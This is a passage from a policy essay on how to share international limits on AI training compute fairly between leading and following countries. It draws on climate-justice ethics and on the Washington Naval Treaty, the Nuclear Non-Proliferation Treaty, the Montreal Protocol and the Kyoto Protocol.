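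The incumbents did not create their gains alone. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced AI, partly because its developers draw on a "global tree of knowledge" that people have built over millennia. The paper contrasts the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free.

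Sharing the forceps would have put nobody in danger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept some limits on sharing knowledge of technologies that could also do great harm, and suggest providing useful tools or services instead. Under their argument, Kenya would therefore have a claim to the benefits of a frontier model, but not necessarily a right to train one.

### Blame and permission

An equal limit would preserve the incumbents' gain if it froze total chips, but a fixed cap on each training run would protect the advantage of their old models only for a time.

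Most latecomers did nothing to cause the danger. China is a partial exception, because its companies also train very capable models and publish many of them. Climate ethicists often say that polluters should pay for the harm they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* discusses the objection that early emitters of greenhouse gases may not have known about the harm. AI developers can't use that excuse for their recent work. They trained much larger models after a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, cited in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

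But past training runs differ from past emissions. Carbon dioxide from 1950 is still warming the planet, while a run that ended in 2023 does no further harm unless the model behaves badly or somebody misuses it. The incumbents contributed to the danger mainly by discovering how to build more powerful AI and pressuring rivals to keep up.

The last step is the weakest if it's meant to justify a higher limit. A village that has never polluted a river still has no right to poison it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of who should reduce emissions from that of who should pay. Developing countries might have a duty to use clean energy, for example, while rich countries have a duty to cover the cost. Similarly, followers might have to obey the same per-run cap as incumbents, who would owe them something for what they give up. If the incumbents refused to compensate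 them, followers would have a better excuse for rejecting the cap, but their training runs would be just as dangerous.

### Six ways to share compute

Philosophers and negotiators have considered several principles for sharing the right to emit greenhouse gases, or the cost of cutting them. Each has a counterpart for AI compute:

| Principle | What it would mean for AI compute | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
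| Equal limits | The same per-run cap, or the same number of chips, for every state | Ignores population and what states already have |
| Equal shares per person | Chip allowances in proportion to population | Ignores everything else that people need |
| Past responsibility | Incumbents get smaller allowances or pay for the cap | Past runs do not build up in the way emissions do |
| Ability to pay | Rich states pay for inspections and compensation | Charges some states that did not cause the danger |
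| Priority to basic needs | Compute for health, food and schooling comes before other uses | Leaves open how to share the rest |
| Grandfathering | Allowances in proportion to the chips each state has now | Rewards whoever moved first |

Dividing the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents equally among 8.2 billion people would give one to every 410 people. The United States would fall from more than 14 million to about 840,000, and China would roughly double its stock to 3.4 million. Africa, which has less than 1% of the world's AI compute according to *LLM Harms* (2025), would rise from under 200,000 to about 3.7 million. The European Union's stock would change little, because it has slightly less than 5% of the compute and slightly more than 5% of the people.

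Scaling a per-run cap with population wouldn't make sense. India could then put about 1,500 times as much compute into a model as Fiji could, but India's larger population wouldn't make its model any safer.

Few philosophers defend grandfathering, but it has some merit. A country that has built its economy around large data centres would lose more by shutting them down than a country that never had any would lose by going without. That seems a good reason to give incumbents time to adjust, but not to let them keep a larger share permanently.

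Some climate ethicists would also place some of the burden on those who benefited from the activity that caused the problem. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* lists this as one of three leading principles. Applied to AI, it would also place some of the burden on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies profit from the chip supply chain.

### Compute for basic needs

In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that basic needs should take priority. According to the University of Edinburgh's *PTRG 13 Oct 2017* (2017), a note on one of Shue's talks, subsistence emissions are those people need to secure their basic right to subsistence, while luxury emissions go beyond a minimally adequate level. Shue thinks it is wrong to ask poor people to give up subsistence emissions so that rich people can keep their luxuries.

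Poor countries could meet many basic needs with little compute. Suppose a national health service answers ten million questions a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 tokens for each. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so the service needs 1.4 x 10^21 FLOP a day. About 40 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could supply that. A real service might need several hundred, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model is answering users.

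Giving priority to basic needs would protect that health service from a very strict total allowance, but it would not justify a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which is enough compute to keep the service going for almost 2,000 years.

Shue's later paper *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* notes that clean energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel. Poor people still need energy, but they have less need to burn coal for it. As small AI models improve, poor countries may similarly have less need for large ones.

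Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, goes further and argues that emissions should not have their own principle of fairness. Caney is an egalitarian, but thinks equality should apply to people's overall share of goods, not to each item, so someone with fewer emission permits could have more of something else. Caney also regards permits as only a means to an end. If one person may emit a tonne of carbon dioxide and another only 0.75 tonnes, Caney sees no unfairness as long as the second person's equipment is efficient enough to give both the same energy.

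Caney would therefore start with what people are entitled to, such as food and health care, and check that the planet can sustain it. He would then work out what emissions this requires, look for substitutes, and let the people involved choose among the options through a political process. For compute, negotiators could start with the same entitlements and check that meeting them would not require dangerous AI. A country might then get medical AI from its own training run, an open model or a foreign company's service.

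These substitutes are imperfect. Caney gives the example of energy from an unpredictable country, and foreign AI can be unreliable too, as Europeans found in June 2026. Caney proposes combining an imperfect substitute with compensation. For AI, that might mean a foreign service plus enough local chips to run an open model if the service stopped.

Compute is also a source of power over others. Having more AI chips might help a country win a war, which emitting more carbon does not do in itself, and a hundred new clinics would not make up for being weaker militarily. We treat some goods, such as the right to vote, separately from people's overall wealth, and governments may see compute the same way. This gives India and China a better reason than Fiji to insist on chips of their own.

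Practical reasons also favor considering compute separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that climate negotiators could reach deadlock if they first had to agree on a general theory of justice. In a thesis on climate burdens, McLaughlin rejects the view that such a theory alone should settle the matter, and proposes exempting subsistence emissions and sharing the costs by ability to pay.

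### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Global warming depends on the total carbon emissions of all countries. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes a single carbon budget shared by all countries, so whatever one country emits is unavailable to the rest. If India emits ten billion tonnes more and the United States ten billion tonnes less, the planet warms by the same amount as before. A treaty can therefore give poor countries larger shares of the budget without making the climate more dangerous.

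Total compute allowances work in much the same way if they are meant to slow AI research worldwide. An American cut of a million chips could offset an extra million in India. Inspectors would still have to watch how India used its chips, since four million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a week.

A per-run cap is different if a single run above some level could produce an AI that nobody can control. Suppose that each run above 10^27 FLOP has a 1% chance of ending in a global catastrophe. If everybody obeys a cap at that level, there are no such runs. If ten followers get an exemption and each does one, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. The incumbents can't offset this by cutting back, because they already do no runs that large, and reducing their permitted runs from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would remove no danger.

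The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global public goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states, such as limiting global warming, from those that depend on the states that contribute the least. Preventing a dangerous training run belongs to the second group, because the least careful state could carry one out even if every other state refrained.

An exemption could also be unfair to other countries that are behind. As *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, AI misuse or malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere. If Brazil got permission for a dangerous training run, Fiji would bear some of the risk, perhaps without any of the benefits.

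The closest comparison in climate policy may be geoengineering, such as blocking some of the sun's rays to cool the planet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this could affect India's monsoon, and that some countries doing it unilaterally would be problematic. It would be strange to argue that a country should be allowed to block more sunlight because it industrialised late.

Fairness can support a larger share of total compute for latecomers, or compensation, but not a per-run cap above the level at which runs become dangerous. If negotiators set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and runs became dangerous only at 10^28, letting latecomers go up to 10^26 would add little risk, and their claim to a higher cap would be much stronger. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and better algorithms probably lower it every year.

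### Who decides what is dangerous?

The danger may be overstated, in which case a strict cap could be a mistake for everybody, especially countries that most need the benefits of better AI. Shue offers a test for precaution that does not require an exact probability. The possible losses must be massive, people must understand how they could happen and see the conditions for them building up, and prevention must not be too burdensome.

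Losing control of advanced AI would meet the condition about losses. People still disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen. The condition about costs is harder to meet in the case of poor countries. Compensation reduces their costs, so it can help justify the cap as well as make it more popular.

Followers may also worry that the incumbents are the only judges of the danger. In the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, objects to a slowdown rather than a compute cap, and accuses the front-runners of trying to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The article also lists Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including a commitment to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years. These purchases give followers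 little reason to take the company's word about the danger, although a company can buy chips and still sincerely want everyone to slow down together.

Other people do assess the danger. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the backing of 29 governments. But most governments have not backed it, and supporting a scientific report is different from choosing a limit in FLOP. Shue also asked what distribution of wealth would make bargaining over a climate treaty fair. A country that could lose its supply of chips by refusing a cap is in a poor position to bargain over where to set it.

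One possible solution is a joint global AI project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a way to make AI development more democratic while the project's members keep the power to restrict it. But the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become very powerful compared with any one member.

Even a limit chosen by impartial experts could be unfair if incumbents kept models that exceeded it. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP is too dangerous for Brazil to build, an American company that already has one should have to explain why it is safe to keep. The company could reasonably answer that people know more about a model that has been in use for a year than about one nobody has trained yet, and that a new run with better algorithms might produce something more capable. These reasons could justify forbidding the new run, but they don't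 show that the incumbent should keep all the profits from its old model.

Making the incumbent withdraw the model would be more equal, but it would also hurt a hospital in Nairobi that used it. If the model is safe enough to keep, giving followers reliable access to it would help them more than withdrawing it. If it isn't, the incumbent should give it up, even though followers have nothing comparable to lose.

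Incumbents could also stop first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the United States might halt its own AI development before other countries do, which would allow more time for an international agreement and show that the country takes the risks seriously. The paper also includes the option of the United States forcing other countries to halt first. Of the six principles in the table, only grandfathering comes close to supporting this second option.

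## What happened when earlier treaties set unequal limits?

Unequal limits have had different results. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and Japan eventually left. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five countries as nuclear powers, yet almost every other country has joined it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave poorer countries ten more years to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and all of them eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required no cuts in greenhouse gases from developing countries, and the United States refused to ratify it.

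The size of the inequality doesn't explain these results. Japan was allowed three-fifths of the American tonnage and gave notice of withdrawal in less than 13 years, while most NPT members are allowed no nuclear weapons and have stayed for decades.

### Three tons for every five

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large fleets of capital ships, which meant battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty they signed with France and Italy, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), ended most of this building. It combined a uniform cap of 35,000 tons on any new capital ship with a different total for each country:

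| Country | Total tonnage of capital ships | Number of ships at the maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 |

The totals were a form of grandfathering, because the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had based the ratio on the ships each navy already had or was building. Britain also kept the 41,200-ton *Hood*, although nobody could now build another ship that size.

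Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender's to win (Oh 2025, *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*). By that measure, Japan could have defended itself with a 70% ratio, which would have left the American fleet 43% stronger, but not with 60%, which left it 67% stronger.

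In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The US Navy had planned to turn Guam into a forward base, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Without it, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from a major base, which partly made up for Japan's lower ratio.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, admitted that the ratio's critics were right from a purely naval standpoint. He accepted the ratio anyway because he thought Japan would be safer on good terms with the United States and Britain. Japan also couldn't afford an arms race with the only country able to lend it money. Kato also recognised the benefit of a deal that required the Americans to reduce their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

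For several years the bargain worked fairly well for Japan. The military's share of government spending fell from 48% in 1920 to 28% in 1930. In 1928 a Japanese navy committee reported that most of the navy thought the treaty had benefited the country. At another naval conference in 1930, Japan negotiated a limit on smaller warships of about 69% of the American level. A crowd at Tokyo Station greeted the negotiators as heroes when they came home.

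The Depression discredited the Japanese politicians who had defended the naval treaties. Young naval officers helped murder the prime minister in May 1932, and over the next two years the navy minister forced out the moderate admirals.

On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Its foreign ministry called the treaty's ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and proposed a common upper limit for all navies, according to the United Press Association's *Full Security*, a news report of the time. Japan's ambassador in Washington offered to discard half of Japan's navy if the others agreed. In this case, the country that was behind asked for a uniform cap, and the leading countries opposed it.

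The United States replied, in Hull (1934), *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments. This argument had some merit. The United States had two oceans to defend, so equal fleets would have made Japan the stronger power in the western Pacific. The other naval powers also refused Japan equal fleets, and Japan withdrew from the London talks in January 1936, as Papers Past's *Naval Policy* records. The limits expired at the end of that year. The historian Stephen Pelz, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, says the naval race that culminated at Pearl Harbor began with the failure of the London talks.

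### Why did Japan leave?

In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), the political scientist Rohan Mukherjee argues that rising powers want the leading powers to recognise them as equals, and will accept material losses to get that recognition. He says they are more likely to cooperate with an institution if newcomers can become leaders in it and its rules treat them without bias. Japan had reasons to feel slighted. In 1919 the Western powers rejected its proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations' founding document, and in 1924 the United States banned Japanese immigration. In 1934 a Japanese ambassador told an American diplomat that his country's hostility to the naval ratio came from resentment of the immigration law, but President Roosevelt called this a "smoke screen".

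Oh points out that explanations based on humiliation alone fit the timing poorly. The worst insults came in 1919 and 1924, yet Japan kept to the limits and signed another naval treaty in 1930. In Oh's account, Japan's leaders saw the treaty as a way to gain status because it let them negotiate alongside the great powers. They changed course only when the Depression destroyed their authority.

Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, puts more weight on the navy's role. By the mid-1930s, the navy had good strategic reasons to oppose the limits, and opposing them was its job. But civilian leaders were too weak to overrule it because of flaws in Japan's government dating from the nineteenth century.

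These explanations are compatible. The 60% ratio stayed the same from 1922 to 1934, so it can't by itself explain why Japan accepted it at first and rejected it later. But it gave the treaty's opponents an effective slogan once they had the power to act. Equal limits would have denied them that slogan, but they might still have gained power. Japan's demands had also grown by 1934. Its negotiators refused to promise to build less than a common limit allowed, because they considered such a promise a disguised version of the old ratio.

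### The states that tested before 1967

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divided countries much more sharply. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections, which the five did not have to accept. An amendment needs the approval of all five, so the other members can't give themselves the same status by a vote of their own.

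The treaty offered three things in return. Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article V promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. In Article VI, all members promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

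India was the most important critic of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, in time for the treaty's deadline, while India could build one but had not tested. In parliament, the opposition politician Ram Manohar Lohia compared the nuclear powers to Brahmins and everybody else to the lowest caste. The foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, answered that India belonged to "an intermediate caste" (Chagla, 1967, *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). He said the treaty should not discriminate, and that nuclear powers should at least agree not to add to their stocks. He also said that India had no ally to protect it and was under "continuing menace" from China.

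The prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, made a similar case in secret. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) complained that the treaty put inspectors only in countries without the bomb and did nothing to reduce the arsenals of countries that had it. But the instructions also show that no likely amendment would have satisfied India. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that any stronger disarmament clauses would not go far enough, and India's delegates were to vote for them and then explain this.

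*NPT@50*, a study of these papers by the Indian defence institute IDSA, concludes that India had decided against signing before the final draft existed, and wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. One official privately doubted that disarmament belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised India to keep arguing that it did, to justify its refusal to sign.

India's complaint of discrimination was still accurate. The papers show only that better terms for non-nuclear states would probably not have changed its decision, because India's main problem was a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons.

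The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to four. India was one of 21 countries that abstained, along with Brazil, Argentina and France, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The other three later joined, but India never signed, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, which gave it much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that Article IV offers the treaty's members.

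### What the others got for giving up the bomb

The offer of peaceful nuclear technology came before the treaty. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States provided research reactors, nuclear materials and training to countries that accepted oversight. The programme spread useful knowledge and some dangerous knowledge. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers then tightened their export rules, so access became more conditional for everyone.

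*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), an article in a Pakistani newspaper, describes this expertise as "leased" because the United States could always take it back. Pakistan's experience supports this, since Washington repeatedly cut off its aid over its nuclear programme. But Pakistan was building a bomb at the time, and a supplier that could never stop deliveries could not have enforced the bargain. The weakness in Article IV is that it specifies no amounts or deadlines, so the suppliers decide what the "fullest possible exchange" means.

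Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. India wanted the technology itself, not a service that the United States would sell, and called the American offer "atomic apartheid". The disputed benefit turned out to be worth almost nothing, because peaceful explosions were dirty and impractical and the nuclear powers gave up on them.

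The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it expire. India's foreign minister repeated the old charge that the treaty was discriminatory in parliament the same month, according to the Rajya Sabha (1995).

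The last three NPT review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without agreement. The final dispute in 2026 was between the United States and Iran over wording about Iran's nuclear programme, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

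Even so, the treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Only India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. Unhappy members have mostly protested from within, for example by negotiating a treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. They have good reasons to stay, since a country that gives up the bomb also gets some assurance that its neighbours won't build one. West Germany and Japan had American protection as well. Most of the others could not have built a bomb in 1968, so they were giving up very little.

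### A delay and a fund

The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before making the same cuts, and its use could grow in the meantime.

China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Together they had about two billion people, so if each person had used 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, the two countries would have consumed 600,000 tonnes annually, at a time when the whole world was using about a million. Growing demand for refrigerators in these two countries could therefore have undone much of the treaty's benefit.

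China and India objected that rich countries had caused almost all of the damage to the ozone layer and that Western companies owned the substitutes. A longer deadline didn't help them pay for new factories or patents. In London in 1990, the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries, mainly China and India, joined. The extra money was about four cents for each person in the two countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

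The money was fairly dependable. Rich countries replenish the fund every three years, using a scale of contributions. Its executive committee has seven seats for rich countries and seven for poor ones, and decisions need a majority in each group. The amended treaty also acknowledges that poorer countries' ability to comply depends on funding and technology. A country that isn't getting enough help can notify the other members, who must then meet to consider what to do. Until they meet, the penalty procedure can't be used against that country.

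The fund probably mattered more than the delay, since the delay had been available since 1987 and had not persuaded either country. But countries outside the treaty also faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and were later to restrict products containing CFCs, which mattered to China because it hoped to export refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett gives these trade rules much of the credit for the treaty's success. The fund and the trade rules arrived at about the same time, so it's hard to say how well either would have worked alone.

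Every country had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and developing countries had almost completely stopped using CFCs by 2010. There was some cheating. Scientists later traced a rise in emissions of one CFC largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the authorities cracked down.

The United States at first opposed the fund because it feared having to pay for a similar one on climate change. It agreed after negotiators added a provision that the fund would not set a precedent for arrangements on other environmental problems.

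### Ninety-five votes to none

The best-known term for unequal duties, "common but differentiated responsibilities," comes from climate negotiations, and campaigners now invoke it for AI. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, a country's duties depend on its responsibility for the problem and its means to solve it. The convention listed the industrial countries that were to take the lead. In 1995 its members agreed that the next treaty would contain no new commitments for the other countries.

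Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7% cut. China, India and Brazil had no targets. At the time, the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the average Chinese person less than three and the average Indian about one.

In the Kyoto climate talks, the objection came from the leading country, the United States. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a treaty limiting industrial countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution mentioned job losses and "trade disadvantages", and said developing countries' emissions could overtake those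 of rich countries by 2015.

The senators voted unanimously for the resolution, but not all of them wanted identical targets. Some supporters of climate action, including John Kerry, voted for it. Robert Byrd, one of its two main sponsors, accepted that developing countries could start with modest commitments that became stricter over time, but he would not accept an exemption for countries that competed with the United States.

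The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The Senate was right about the trend in emissions, since China became the largest emitter a few years later and now emits more than twice as much as the United States. But China also had a strong case for accepting limits later, because its emissions per person in 1997 were about a seventh of the American level. That case was much harder to defend to Americans because the treaty had no rule for imposing limits on a country as it grew richer.

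The Kyoto Protocol let developing countries earn money by cutting emissions and selling the resulting credits to companies in rich countries. But their income depended on demand for the credits, and the price collapsed around 2012.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries are no longer assigned targets. Each sets its own and is expected to announce a more ambitious one every five years. The agreement keeps the phrase about differentiated responsibilities and adds a reference to "different national circumstances", but there is no longer a list of countries without targets. Nearly every country joined, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2020, and again in January 2026 after it had rejoined. Countries' combined targets also fall short of what they agreed was necessary.

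Self-set targets can work to some extent for carbon because every tonne avoided helps. They would work badly for a per-run cap because one country that chose a dangerously high limit could defeat the purpose of everyone else's limits.

### What made the difference

| | Washington | NPT | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for what lower-ranked states gave up | Partial: fewer American bases nearby | Partial: nuclear power, or an ally's protection | Good: other chemicals | None needed |
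| Payment | None | Promised, with no amounts | Regular, through a fund | Depended on the price of credits |
| End of the unequal treatment | Only by a new agreement | None | After ten years | No fixed date |
| Did leaders fear being overtaken? | Yes, at sea | They feared new nuclear rivals | Hardly | Yes, in trade |

Substitutes seem to have made the most difference to whether countries accepted the limits. Refrigerators that use other gases keep food just as cold, so China and India could give up CFCs without giving up refrigeration. But nuclear power stations would not have protected India from a Chinese bomb. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally had a tolerable substitute in the alliance, and Chagla complained that India was not under "anybody's umbrella".

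Reliable payment works well when there is a good substitute, because it is clear what the money has to buy. The Multilateral Fund, for example, could calculate the cost of converting a factory. There was no similar way to calculate how much would compensate Japan for feeling inferior, or India for facing China without a nuclear bomb.

Leading countries were also more generous when they didn't expect to be overtaken. The American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes, so a worldwide phase-out posed little threat to it. In 1997, the US Senate had no similar reassurance about competition from China's factories.

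Making unequal ranks permanent does not always shorten a treaty's life. The NPT's top rank has no end date, but the treaty has outlasted the Washington limits, which any member could end with two years' notice. A permanent lower rank matters little to a country that never expected to rise. It matters most to rising powers, as Mukherjee would predict. He lists the NPT among the relatively fair and open institutions with which China cooperates, but that is from China's point of view, and China has the top rank because it tested its bomb 26 months before the treaty's deadline for qualifying.

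These are only four cases, chosen with their outcomes already known, and they differ in many more ways than the table shows. Two are about weapons and two about pollution. The only case with both a good substitute and reliable payment also had the cheapest problem to solve, so we can't tell which feature explains its success. Other cases would have given a different impression. For example, the Treaty of Versailles imposed strict military limits on Germany alone, and Hitler openly repudiated them in 1935. A treaty's survival also doesn't prove that it worked, since nobody knows how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the NPT.

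### Is compute more like battleships or refrigerators?

Strategically, compute looks more like battleships, because large stocks of chips are expensive, they bring prestige and military power, and the leaders fear being overtaken. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues against binding AI limits and uses the Washington treaty as a warning. It argues that the treaty left the countries that obeyed it with navies built around limits that Japan no longer observed, and that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" for AI.

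The second claim is too strong. The institute is right that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, but a compute cap would count chips or FLOP, which have a lot in common with tonnage, including its faults. Navies could get more fighting power from each ton, and Japan responded to the ratio by improving its ships and building more of the types the treaty did not restrict. It also built cruisers heavier than it admitted. Better algorithms would similarly let a country get more from each permitted FLOP, and these gains would probably come much faster than improvements in ships did.

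The danger described in the first claim is real, but it depends on the kind of cap. Japan gave two years' notice, and a battleship took several years to build, so its rivals had time to respond. Under a per-run cap, a country with 290,000 idle or reassignable H100s could leave the treaty and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A total allowance would give more warning, because a country that had kept to a small stock would first have to obtain the chips.

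Like CFCs and nuclear fuel, compute is made by only a few companies, which makes limits easier to enforce. It also has a partial substitute, since a country that can't train a frontier model can still use someone else's. For a hospital, that may be nearly as good a substitute as the coolants that replaced CFCs, but a defence ministry would be depending on an outside supplier, much as some countries depend on an ally's nuclear weapons.

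A cap could also create a cut-off date like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. This would happen if incumbents could keep the models they had trained before a certain day and nobody else could train an equivalent. Unlike old bombs, those models would lose their advantage as algorithms improved, which would help followers unless the cap fell just as fast.

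## How could followers be given larger or later allowances?

Negotiators could give followers more room in at least four ways. They could let followers keep adding compute until they reach the incumbents' level, move national shares of compute closer to shares of population, issue permits that countries may trade, or set one limit on training runs while letting the number of chips vary. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes the general principle of matching a country's obligations to its level of development, its technological capacity and its ability to govern AI. This follows the example of climate agreements and the special treatment of developing countries in trade rules. Turning the principle into specific allowances is harder, and which countries benefit depends on the allowances chosen.

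### Letting followers climb

Suppose a treaty bans new training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the incumbents already have models trained with 10^27 FLOP. Under a delay like the Montreal Protocol's, the ban would apply to the incumbents at once. Followers could train models with up to 10^27 FLOP until a deadline, perhaps ten years later, when the ban would apply to them too.

Both limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability drops by two-thirds each year, a run of 10^27 FLOP in four years' time would produce a model as good as one that takes 8 x 10^28 today. Followers would then build models far more capable than the incumbents' and than any that had been tested. A ceiling that fell at the same rate as the compute requirement would prevent this, and a follower with the latest methods would still need less compute each year to catch up.

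The right length for the delay is hard to determine because it depends on whether the ceiling falls. In the earlier example, a country that starts at 10^23 FLOP and doubles its compute every year would need about five years to reach the falling ceiling but 13 to reach a fixed one. If the treaty also stopped progress in algorithms, the ceiling would stay fixed, and a ten-year delay would end before the country caught up.

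The climate paper *Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)* (Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss, 2006) proposed that a developing country should start moving towards the common limit when its emissions per person passed a certain percentage above the world average, rather than on a fixed date. An AI version could use compute per person or the quality of a country's best model. The choice would matter a great deal to China, which has about 17% of the world's people and perhaps 10% of its AI chips. China would still be a follower by compute per person, but its best models are only about six months behind. The United States would surely prefer the test based on model quality.

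That test would need outside evaluators as well as people to check training records, and a follower would have a reason to make its best model look worse than it is. Incumbents could cheat too, by training through a subsidiary in a country whose delay had not expired. Even if nobody cheated, a deadline might encourage followers to rush through large training runs that they would otherwise put off.

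The incumbents' companies would lose the most, since they would have to give up their next models while competitors caught up. The delay could also make everyone less safe. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, argues against freezing the frontier while laggards catch up. Because AI already helps to build its successors, progress would probably speed up as developers got closer to a dangerous system. The owner of a harmless model could therefore be only months away from building a dangerous one. The essay proposes setting the limit so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI.

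On that view the incumbents' present level is too high, and the essay favours destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest models. This would bring the incumbents closer to the followers, but it could not bring anybody below the best open models, because people all over the world have already downloaded them. The essay puts those models 6–8 months behind the leaders. A rollback to that level would therefore do more for equality than a ten-year delay, at least in model quality, but the incumbents would find it much harder to accept.

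### Moving shares towards population

A treaty that limits total compute could start from each country's present share and move gradually towards its share of the world's people. Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, worked out a formula of this kind for dividing up the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit. Sharing by current emissions would leave developing countries with little room to grow. Sharing by population would require North America to cut its emissions by more than 15% a year. They therefore blended the two:

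share = (1 − w) x current share + w x population share

Every country keeps its current share when w is 0, and shares depend only on population when w is 1. Raupach and Davis applied a single value of w to the whole carbon quota, but a compute treaty could raise w in steps from 0 to 1.

For illustration, take the 75% of large AI clusters that Epoch AI placed in the United States in May 2025, and the American 4.2% of world population. Halfway through, at w = 0.5, the American share is

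0.5 x 75% + 0.5 x 4.2% = 39.6%.

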